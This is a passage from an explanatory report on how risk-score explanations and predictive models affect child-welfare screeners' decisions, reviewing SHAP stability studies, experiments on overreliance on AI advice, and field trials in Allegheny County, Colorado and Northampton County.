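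Screeners in the same study wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The model's scores can't show this. If the model predicts a lower score for families with one fewer past referral, that doesn't mean removing a referral from the record would make a child safer.

### Checking an explanation before anyone sees it

An explanation should first be faithful to what the model does. Analysts can check that the contributions add up to the score, then change one input and see whether the score moves as the explanation implies. The additive list passes both tests. The Shapley list for the tree-based model passes the first but can fail the second, as the caregiver's record showed. If the screen lists only the ten largest factors, it needs a line for the combined contribution of the others, or the visible contributions won't add up to the score.

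The next check is whether the explanation is stable across runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person the same and reran the SHAP software with different samples of 100 background cases. In one example, a model confidently turned down a loan applicant. The top three factors in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, they were savings, the status of the current account and credit history.

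How often this happened varied a lot. With a neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs disagreed about the top factor 43% of the time. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people each, the usual top factor ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. The sizes of the contributions typically changed little, but a small change can reorder contributions that are nearly equal. If a screen ranks factors of +0.12 and +0.11 as fourth and fifth, the difference between them may be too small to justify that order.

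Hwang and colleagues also tried condensing the background data into clusters. This made reruns much more consistent with one another, but on the borrower data, 78% to 90% of the lists had a clearly different top three from a run that used all the training data. Agencies therefore can't treat consistency as proof that an explanation is right.

The hotline avoids this source of variation because its model is additive, but retraining can still change the weights. Its analysts should compare the lists from all 100 versions. If earlier referrals are near the top in almost every version while the contribution of a caregiver's record ranges from −0.10 to +1.10, the screener should see the earlier referrals and a warning about the caregiver's record. Training on more past cases should help, since *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* cites evidence that explanations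 from equally good models become more stable as the training data grows.

More data may not make explanations agree when the models are of different types. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP lists for people whom all five classified the same way. The rank correlation between two lists (1 means the same order) was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana argues that this gap persists with unlimited data whenever factors interact, because a linear model can't represent the interaction.

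The figures probably exaggerate the problem. "Classified the same way" means only that the models put a person on the same side of a threshold, so scores of 0.51 and 0.95 would count as agreement, even though the explanations for such different scores should differ. Some of the disagreement may also come from the study's use of one version of SHAP for the tree-based models and another for the logistic regression. In a supporting experiment, retraining a tree-based model with a new random seed left its explanations exactly the same, which suggests that the seed had no effect and the experiment compared identical models.

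Its most striking example involves defendants whom every model rated high-risk in the COMPAS data. The main reason was prior convictions in one model and age in another. But in the detailed example of one defendant, those two factors ranked highest in both models, in opposite order. The order would matter to a lawyer, but the two explanations are largely compatible.

Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of models for each person, and treating no single explanation as definitive when the average is below 0.5. In tests with a model left out of the average, that model's explanation agreed 34% of the time when the average was below 0.5 and 89% of the time when it was above 0.7. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, so an agency would have to test them on its own cases.

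Different explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. But it argues that most such comparisons are uninformative because the methods calculate different things. They may use different baselines, as in the example where earlier referrals went from +0.80 to −0.60. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle interactions and related factors, and divides cases into regions where these matter less.

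Analysts can learn from comparing two explanation methods only if they give both the same baseline, background data and output. If the methods still disagree about the hotline's additive model, the cause is probably a software error. With a complex model, disagreement may instead mean that no short list of factors describes the prediction well.

Finally, the worker has to understand the factor names. The Colorado model behind Sibyl was a LASSO regression, which people often consider easy to interpret, but it used 461 inputs. They included the child's age as a number and a separate yes/no field for each age group, so one age field could have a large contribution while another had none. Zytek and colleagues merged such fields and added their contributions together. They also replaced "Child has siblings: False" with "Child does not have siblings". Because "positive contribution" sounded like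 good news, the screen instead showed "risk factors" and "protective factors", terms screeners already used.

### Sibyl in Colorado

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. They first watched screeners decide cases without the score, then had three teams review real past referrals with the score added to the usual case information. The teams tended to ignore the score when they disagreed with it, and one team said they wished they "knew how we got to the score".

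The researchers then designed five kinds of explanation. Screeners preferred the factor list from the start, partly because they already spent much of each five-to-ten-minute discussion weighing risk and protective factors. The "what if" screen let users change a family's details and see how the score changed, but screeners worried that users would read it as advice about what to do. They rejected the similar-cases screen for live decisions because their practice discourages judging one family by another and the comparison could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. County officials still thought it could be useful for reviewing unusual scores afterwards.

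In the final study, 13 screeners made 73 assessments of seven cases and noted which screens had helped:

| Screen | Assessments where screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors and contributions for this case | 91.8% |
| Past cases with the same score | 20.5% |
| "What if" changes | 16.4% |
| Most important factors in the model overall | 0% |

The low figures may partly reflect the time limit. Screeners thought the two screens about the model in general could be useful in training, but they had little interest in how the model worked. MIT News quotes one of the researchers, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, as saying that screeners wanted to know why the model's prediction differed from their intuition.

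The 91.8% measures opinion, and the researchers did not test whether decisions improved. They combined real descriptions of referrals with artificial data about the families, so they had no true outcomes for comparison. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own view. Some may have called the list helpful because it confirmed what they already thought, which would do little to help them catch a bad score.

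The list still lowered some screeners' trust in a score, for good reasons, when the model had missed a key fact or its weights seemed wrong for young children left alone. Zytek and colleagues also warn that the order of the factors could influence decisions. Their final design can show risk and protective factors side by side, as screeners do in their own discussions.

### Redesigning the Allegheny screen

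The Allegheny workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had much more experience with a score. The researchers showed 12 call screeners and supervisors up to ten ideas for a new screen, though some ran out of time and saw only a few. Six of the eight who saw a list of factors that the tool did and did not use found it helpful. One supervisor expected to use it to justify overriding a score. Another also wanted the weight of each factor, especially for income and public assistance, which could be sources of bias.

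Some workers needed more than a factor's name and weight. One screener who was shown "this is the mother's fourth referral" immediately asked what was in the reports. They might all concern the same incident, or come from neighbours reporting each other in a feud. The hotline's +0.80 would be the same whether three reports were credible or malicious, so each factor should link to the records behind it.

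Workers preferred a warning that listed what was unusual about a case to a curve showing the range of possible scores, because the warning matched their own idea of uncertainty as missing or unreliable information. Two said they would use only the curve's peak. One supervisor thought even the warning was unnecessary, since anyone reading the referral would notice that it named no perpetrator.

Opinions about similar cases were more divided than in Colorado. Six of nine workers thought they would be at least somewhat useful, and one expected them to help support a recommendation. A supervisor objected, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." That objection applies equally to the score, which also estimates this family's risk from other families' outcomes.

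All eight Allegheny workers who saw a design that let them change the tool's inputs liked it. Sibyl's "what if" screen did poorly in Colorado, but it was meant for exploring how the model behaved, whereas the Allegheny workers wanted to correct a score they considered wrong. They complained that the score took into account dead relatives and others with no role in the child's life. One supervisor wanted to discount a father's jail term from ten years ago because he had since turned his life around. The Allegheny workers also saw only a sketch, and they might have liked the design less if they had used it during a busy shift.

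These requests combine two kinds of change that an agency should treat differently. Removing another family's referral corrects an error, and the new score of 0.19 is the one the model should have given. The record of the father's jail term, however, is accurate. The model learned from records that included old jail terms, so deleting his would give him the score of a man who had never been to jail. The hotline has no evidence that such edited scores are calibrated. Screeners might also delete facts more readily for parents they liked.

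The workers suggested requiring a written reason for every change and including both scores in the report to the supervisor as safeguards. The hotline could go further and allow only factual corrections to change the score. The screener would then record the father's recovery beside the score, as a reason to depart from the model's estimate.

All five workers the researchers asked said that they and the tool were judging different kinds of risk, a disagreement that even a perfect explanation of the score wouldn't resolve. The tool predicts removal within two years, while some of the workers were thinking about whether the child would be safe over the next days or months. A low score can therefore be correct even when the screener is right to worry. The screen should name the predicted event above the list of factors, so that the screener doesn't search the list for an error to explain the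 disagreement.

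## Whether explanations help people catch bad scores

Screeners in Colorado liked their factor lists, but nobody tested whether the lists improved their decisions. Researchers have run many such tests on other tasks, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies. People who saw a prediction with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and people who saw only the prediction by 0.09.

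A standard deviation here measures how much accuracy varies from one participant to the next. Suppose it is 12 percentage points. An effect of 0.52 then means about six more correct decisions in every 100, and 0.09 means about one more. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction, and the small remainder depends on which studies are counted:

| Studies comparing explanations with the prediction alone | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
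|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Factor lists and highlighted features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag judged the risk of bias from details such as how researchers assigned people to groups and how many participants they excluded from the analysis. The most careful studies found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The three types of explanation also did not differ significantly from one another, so the table gives no reason to prefer factor lists to counterfactuals.

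These tasks were very different from casework. Participants guessed people's incomes, judged whether a meal was high in fat, or decided whether a borrower would repay a loan. Every case had a right answer, and participants usually had only the facts that the model had. A hotline score of 23% can't be right or wrong in this sense, and the pooled figure is very weak evidence of whether a screener would notice a wrong record or a miscalibrated score.

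### Higher accuracy, fewer caught errors

Average accuracy also combines how often people follow good advice with how often they reject bad advice, and an agency needs to know each separately. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people follow 85% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, so they get 68 + 8 = 76 cases right. If explanations only make the advice more convincing, people might follow 95% of the correct advice and 85% of the wrong advice, and get 76 + 3 = 79 cases right. Accuracy rises, but people catch three of the system's 20 errors instead of eight.

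Bansal and colleagues found signs of this kind of persuasion in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong, and their answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the prediction and a confidence figure.

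Professionals can also miss a model's errors when they see an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw explanations meant to show which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

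In a more recent experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of 27 students solving visual puzzles. The students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI system's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI system's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI system's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The study is small, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy from the explanations.

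### Did counterfactuals work better for loans?

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI help. Another saw a prediction with its confidence and the model's overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation, which was a factor list, similar past cases, a rule or counterfactuals. They conclude that counterfactuals improved participants' accuracy but factor lists did not.

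The planned test doesn't support the contrast between factor lists and counterfactuals. Factor lists raised the odds of a correct decision by about 40% (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals by about 48% (p = 0.015). These effects are very close, and neither is significant at the 0.01 threshold Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

The evidence that counterfactuals help comes from a follow-up analysis that separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Cau and Spano interpret it to mean that counterfactuals made people follow correct predictions more often, but may also have lowered accuracy on them. These can't both be true, because following a correct yes-or-no prediction always produces a correct decision. The figures make sense if the statistical model uses wrong predictions as its baseline. On that reading, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct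 decision when the prediction was wrong, and made almost no difference when it was right.

That is what an agency would want from an explanation. But each person saw only three wrong predictions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication before an agency chooses counterfactuals on this basis. Across the study, between 72% and 85% of participants agreed with each wrong prediction. Some of them would probably have made the same mistake without the model, since models often err on cases that also mislead people.

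### When checking is cheap

One possible reason for these weak results is that most explanations are too much work to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching a mistake. They tested this by asking participants to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

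The highlighted path reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most effort, but not clearly in small and medium-sized ones. People given written directions ("left, up, right") instead of the highlighted path accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. People also accepted wrong answers less often when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In an exploratory test, 15 people saw a version in which the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

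*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument about explanations in general. An explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer, and a faithful account of how the model reached its answer usually doesn't. The paper lists 29 experiments. In the five where explanations let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did as well when shown only a prediction and a confidence figure.

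That is a striking pattern, but the authors sorted the experiments themselves, after the results were known. They put law-school questions among the tasks where explanations didn't allow checking. Cohen and colleagues later gave 80 students questions of this type, with AI advice that was right 60% of the time:

| What students saw | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
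|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with AI-written explanations were more accurate than the AI system alone. The expert explanations from Bansal's experiment helped much less, so whether people can check an answer seems to depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task. The gain in accuracy was clear, but the evidence that students caught more errors is weaker. Each group saw 80 wrong predictions in total. Students with AI-written explanations corrected 38 of them, and students who saw only the prediction corrected 22. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so at least one of them is probably a mistake.

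A screener can't check a hotline score the way someone can check whether a maze path runs through a wall, because nothing on the screen can prove whether a court will remove a child within two years. The screener can check only the facts behind the score, as in the case where the new referral turned out to include another family's report.

Even that check has to be quick. Suppose one factor list in 50 contains an error that would change the recommendation, and correcting it does half as much good as a needless investigation does harm. Checking every list then gains an average of 1% of that harm per referral. If the harm equals 20 hours of staff time, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 12 minutes. A screener may therefore be right to skip it if it means searching three databases, but has no reason to skip it if each report can be opened from the list.

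### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another view is that people could use explanations but don't bother to think about them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked participants to choose ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in meals, and tested ways to make them think, such as delaying the advice or requiring them to answer first. These "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, they also made people reject more correct advice, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

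Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite effect on a task closer to casework. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university student-support office and to decide which students were likely to drop out and needed extra help. The simulated AI system was right about 11 of the 15 students. Half of the participants answered before seeing its prediction. About half of those who did, and about half of those who didn't, also saw the three factors that best fitted the prediction.

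Making their own decision before seeing the advice raised participants' odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%, and explanations had no significant effect on those odds. The researchers suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion. The explanations gave participants little chance to spot an error, because the software always picked factors that supported the prediction, even when the prediction was wrong.

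Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI system, so the effect of deciding first may depend on expertise or on the task. An agency that asks screeners to record their own judgement first can't assume this will make them more critical of the score.

The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on what workers say, because people's stated trust in the system was only weakly related to how often they followed it (a correlation of 0.25). Explanations slightly raised stated trust among people who had decided first and lowered it among the others, without a matching change in what they did.

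### Persuasion, laziness or the cost of checking

The written maze directions were hard to check, but they didn't make people accept more wrong answers, as they should have if explanations mainly persuade. In Cohen's visual puzzles, everyone answered before seeing the explanation. That should have helped them use it if the main problem is that people fail to think, but the explanations still did not improve accuracy. The AI-written explanations for law-school questions helped a great deal, even though people didn't have to answer first.

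If lack of effort is the main problem, people who enjoy hard thinking should also benefit more from explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign of this in their largest mazes, and Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy on loans. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a later analysis of loan and hiring decisions, reports that factor lists made these people more likely to copy wrong, low-confidence predictions, while making others less likely to. That result is weak evidence because it comes from only 133 decisions and the paper's percentages don't match its regression table.

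The effort of checking explains more of this evidence than the other two accounts do. It is also the only one of the three that researchers tested by varying the proposed cause while keeping the task the same. But they tested it mostly on mazes, and the results don't rule out that explanations persuade people when there is nothing to check. Bansal's participants accepted more wrong advice when it came with an explanation, and Cohen's students became more confident without becoming more accurate.

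A factor list at the hotline may help the screener catch a wrong record, but it may also make a miscalibrated score more convincing when every fact on the list is true.

### Feedback and learning

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 74 studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) to see whether people with AI help did better than both the people alone and the AI system alone. On average, they did worse than the better of the two. A combination can fail this test even when the system helps the person a lot, for example if the person is right 70% of the time, the system 90% and the two together 80%. Combinations tended to pass when people alone were better than the system. Neither explanations nor confidence figures accounted for gains.

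Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, replied that these experiments gave people almost no chance to learn when to trust the system. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback on outcomes.

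Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that when people received explanations but no feedback, people and models together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This pattern would make sense if people need to see some outcomes before they can tell which explanations accompany good predictions.

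The evidence for a gain is weak, though. Only 24 results came from studies with both, and their 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. No study gave feedback to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. A little feedback may also not be enough. Cau and Spano told participants the right answer after each of eight practice loans, but most still agreed with the wrong predictions afterwards.

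Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder, and a hotline's feedback is both. Families who had recently moved, for example, had scores of 0.35 but an actual removal rate of 0.20. A screener who handled 20 of these referrals would expect seven removals and see about four. Accurate scores would produce four or fewer about 12% of the time, so even a screener who remembered all 20 outcomes two years later couldn't be confident that the scores were wrong. With 200 cases, the agency's analysts can detect the error and tell the screeners about it.

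Screeners can learn to spot wrong records much faster, because they don't have to wait for a court's decision. A training exercise could put another family's report into an old case, show the score and the factor list, and reveal the error as soon as the screener decides.

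## What happened when agencies and hospitals gave workers scores

After Allegheny County launched its hotline tool in August 2016, a software fault showed wrong scores to some screeners who were deciding real cases. The fault lasted into late 2017, long enough for researchers to study whether trained workers follow a wrong score when a child's safety may depend on it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

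This was the glitch mentioned earlier, which replaced some facts about a family's past with zeros. At the invented hotline, it could change the new family's count of earlier referrals from three to zero. The count's contribution to the log-odds would drop from +0.80 to −0.10, and the corrected score from 0.23 to 0.13. The score would look unremarkable to the screener, even though the family's file would still contain all three referrals.

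De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each referral should have had and compared it with the one displayed. At the time, a removal-risk score of 18 or more gave a referral a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All with the mandatory label | 66% |
| With the mandatory label only because of the fault | 57% |
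| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. They were better at correcting for scores that were too low. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

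This pattern doesn't prove that anyone noticed a bad score. If screeners had never looked at the scores, and had investigated 60% of families with a worrying history and 30% of the rest, the table would look much the same, because they could already see the history in the files.

But screeners did respond to the tool. After the launch, the county investigated 71% of the referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory label, compared with 58% of similar referrals before it. The overall share of referrals investigated stayed at about 45%. The rise from 58% to 71% is odd if the number on the screen made no difference within this group. Perhaps having any score prompted screeners to look harder at family histories, or there may have been too few large errors for the data to show a real effect.

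The comparison is also flawed because the researchers recalculated the scores later, when some records named different people as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation turned up a relative with a long criminal record, that discovery could raise the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

The outcomes of the investigations are more convincing. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators, who never see the score, opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. The screeners had picked out families that another worker, after a home visit, also thought needed help.

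Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated these referrals less often only when the displayed score was in the top range. A missing report may be easier to find than a reason for reassurance. Judges in Maryland did the opposite in a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When clerical errors changed the recommended sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

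### What screeners could see besides the score

The study couldn't test why screeners made these decisions, but De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed likely reasons with county staff. The most important is that screeners still had the information from the call and the full data system, where the family's history was correct. A screener could therefore compare a score of 13% with the family's file and find, for example, three reports that the score didn't seem to account for.

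The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether reasons would have helped. A list of factors showing "earlier referrals: 0" might have exposed the fault within days. But screeners might also have trusted the list as a summary of the file, stopped opening the file, and missed more errors. Nobody has tested either possibility at a real hotline.

Experience may also matter, since these screeners had learned to read the records before any score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making (2022)*, another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. That could mean newer workers rely on the score too much, or that senior workers rely on it too little. An agency with high staff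 turnover will gradually lose the people who know how to decide without a score. It could teach new screeners that skill by having them work through old cases using only the records.

### Investigations of Black and white children

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions that Allegheny County staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule in which the score alone decided, and every child with a score of 15 or more was investigated. The table leaves out reports where staff had no choice.

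| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The racial gap when workers used the tool was less than half what it would have been had the score alone decided. But the county has never let the score decide, and the workers' gap was only about two points smaller than before the tool. The comparison also favours the workers because it uses a cut-off of 15, which produces one of the largest gaps for the score alone. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because such scores appeared on screen as "high risk" and the rule would have led to about as many investigations as the county carried out. The workers' gap was still smaller at every cut-off they tried from 10 upwards.

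A smaller gap doesn't show that the scores workers rejected were wrong. Workers disagreed with the rule about more than a third of all Black children: they dismissed 22% whom the rule would have investigated, and investigated about 13% whom it would have dismissed. The score predicted its target outcomes better than the workers' decisions did, but the workers were not trying to predict those outcomes. The researchers observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021 and found that staff weighed everything they knew about a referral and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

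Human discretion can also widen racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues cite Alex Albright, who found in a study of bail decisions that judges departed from a risk tool's recommendations in ways that treated Black defendants more harshly. The resulting gap was larger than under the tool alone or in the judges' earlier decisions.

Studies of the Allegheny tool disagree on how often staff overrode it. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors dismissed 21% of children with the mandatory label, while the study of the fault implies 34%. The two analyses cover different periods and exclude different referrals, which may explain part of the difference.

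Both studies also describe the tool's first version. The current version no longer predicts new reports, as the county notes in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), and it has different override rules, so screeners may not catch errors at the same rate.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 to test whether scores improve children's lives. The trial included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Each weekday, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. They looked up every referral in the tool, which showed scores for a randomly chosen group of households and withheld them for the rest to create a comparison group.

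The score summarised family history that workers could already look up and used nothing from the current report. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The screen showed no reasons for the score. It showed the probability of removal in a corner, but teams seem to have discussed only the rank, as teams in Douglas County did.

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have about 13 injury admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 in the other group. This 21% reduction was 29% in an earlier version of the paper. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068), and its standard error implies a 95% interval from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. The main outcome, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

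The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring families more often. This makes sense if a high score reflects a long history that the agency already knows about. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have added little. The law also requires a team to consider whether the new allegation amounts to abuse or neglect, which the score can't show.

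Teams with the score chose different families to investigate. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower than when teams had no score. In the cases they did refer for investigation, investigators found injuries about 11% of the time, compared with 6% without the score.

The best evidence on whether teams could recognize a misleading score comes from children who scored 20 but whose families the teams did not investigate. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden from teams, and about 0.1 above when teams could see it. The difference is only suggestive (p = 0.070), but it implies that teams who saw a 20 and still did not investigate usually had a good reason. Grimon and Mills conclude that forcing teams to investigate all such families would have brought little further benefit.

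The meeting notes give some idea of how the teams did this. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Both increases were about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. That would also fit the puzzling result in Allegheny County, where the tool seemed to change decisions even when it showed the wrong number.

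Nearly all the benefit came from complex referrals, which the researchers identified in three ways:

| Sign of complexity | Share of children | Effect on harm index without this sign | Effect with this sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes expressed uncertainty | 52% | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Discussion lasted 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Recent hospital visit of a kind linked to harm | 16% | 0.00 | −0.32 |

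(Effects are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less harm.)

Children in complex cases had more harm to prevent, which can explain only part of the larger effect among them. In the group without scores, children whose notes expressed uncertainty had only slightly more harm than the others, about 0.09 standard deviations, and this difference disappeared in the group with scores. The result is encouraging for an agency considering whether to withhold scores in difficult cases. Scores helped most in those cases in this trial, probably because the team could combine them with other information.

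The trial also found that, among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. This gap vanished when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of these comparisons include as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Workers elsewhere in Colorado were much less receptive. In the Douglas County meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. Caseworkers did not object in principle to using a score, but they rarely changed a decision to match it. Ignoring the middle scores is partly sensible, since workers learn little from an average score about how a family differs from others. It becomes a problem if the agency's threshold lies there, because scores just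 above and just below it should lead to different decisions.

Those transcripts can't show whether the decisions were right. Grimon and Mills cite a randomised evaluation of a similar tool in another agency, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. That evaluation was too small to detect effects on children, because of disruption from Covid-19 and the way the researchers had randomised families.

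### Supervisors who did follow the highest scores

The second randomised trial had different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score alongside the usual case records when they were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months.

When workers had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

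The Colorado teams used the score mainly to decide which families to look at differently, whereas the Northampton supervisors acted on the score's ranking. The stage of the case may explain the difference. A hotline team has a new allegation that isn't among the model's inputs, and often has to reject a high-scoring referral because the allegation is weak. A supervisor dividing attention among existing cases may have less new information to weigh against the score.

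The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in hospital admissions. A child in foster care no longer lives with their parents, so neighbours and teachers could stop reporting the parents whether or not the placement was the right decision. Reports were also a poor guide to injuries in Colorado, where injuries appeared to fall but the number of new reports did not change significantly. The Northampton result is good evidence that supervisors responded to high scores, but weaker evidence that they recognised which of those scores deserved a response.

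### Effects that faded

Both trials lasted less than a year and a half, and workers may treat a tool differently once they are used to it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) followed a large county in the western United States for longer. In December 2021, the county introduced a score similar to the Allegheny tool, whose development Vaithianathan led. Because of a software limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

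In the study's most detailed model, teams that used the score were about nine percentage points less likely to investigate low-risk and medium-risk referrals. Their rate of investigating high-risk referrals did not clearly change. The effects were concentrated in the early months and then faded, even though teams appeared to consult the score more and more. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams had either learned to disregard the score or learned so much from it that they no longer needed it. They add that the score may have become less accurate.

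These explanations call for opposite responses. If teams have absorbed what they learned from the score, the agency can leave things alone, but if they look at it only out of habit, the agency is paying for a tool that has no effect on their decisions. Usage figures can't distinguish the two, because staff keep opening the screen in both cases.

The study's design is too weak to establish how large the effects were. Its abstract describes a difference-in-differences analysis, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. But according to its limitations section, this was impossible because the timestamps were too unreliable to distinguish morning meetings from afternoon ones before the launch. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 for both. Some or all of that difference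 may have existed before the launch.

The study's results also conflict. In one table, 56% of children had another report within two years when teams had used the score, compared with 51% when they hadn't. In another, children were about three percentage points less likely to have another report when teams had used the score. The study is therefore a reason to keep checking whether a score affects decisions, but it doesn't refute the randomised trials.

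The Colorado trial provides only limited evidence that the benefit lasts. Harm fell by similar amounts among children who entered in the first three quarters of the trial, but not among those who entered in the last quarter. Grimon and Mills think the hospital data ended too soon after those children's referrals to show a reduction, but the results would look the same if the teams had lost interest.

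### Judges whose overrides made decisions worse

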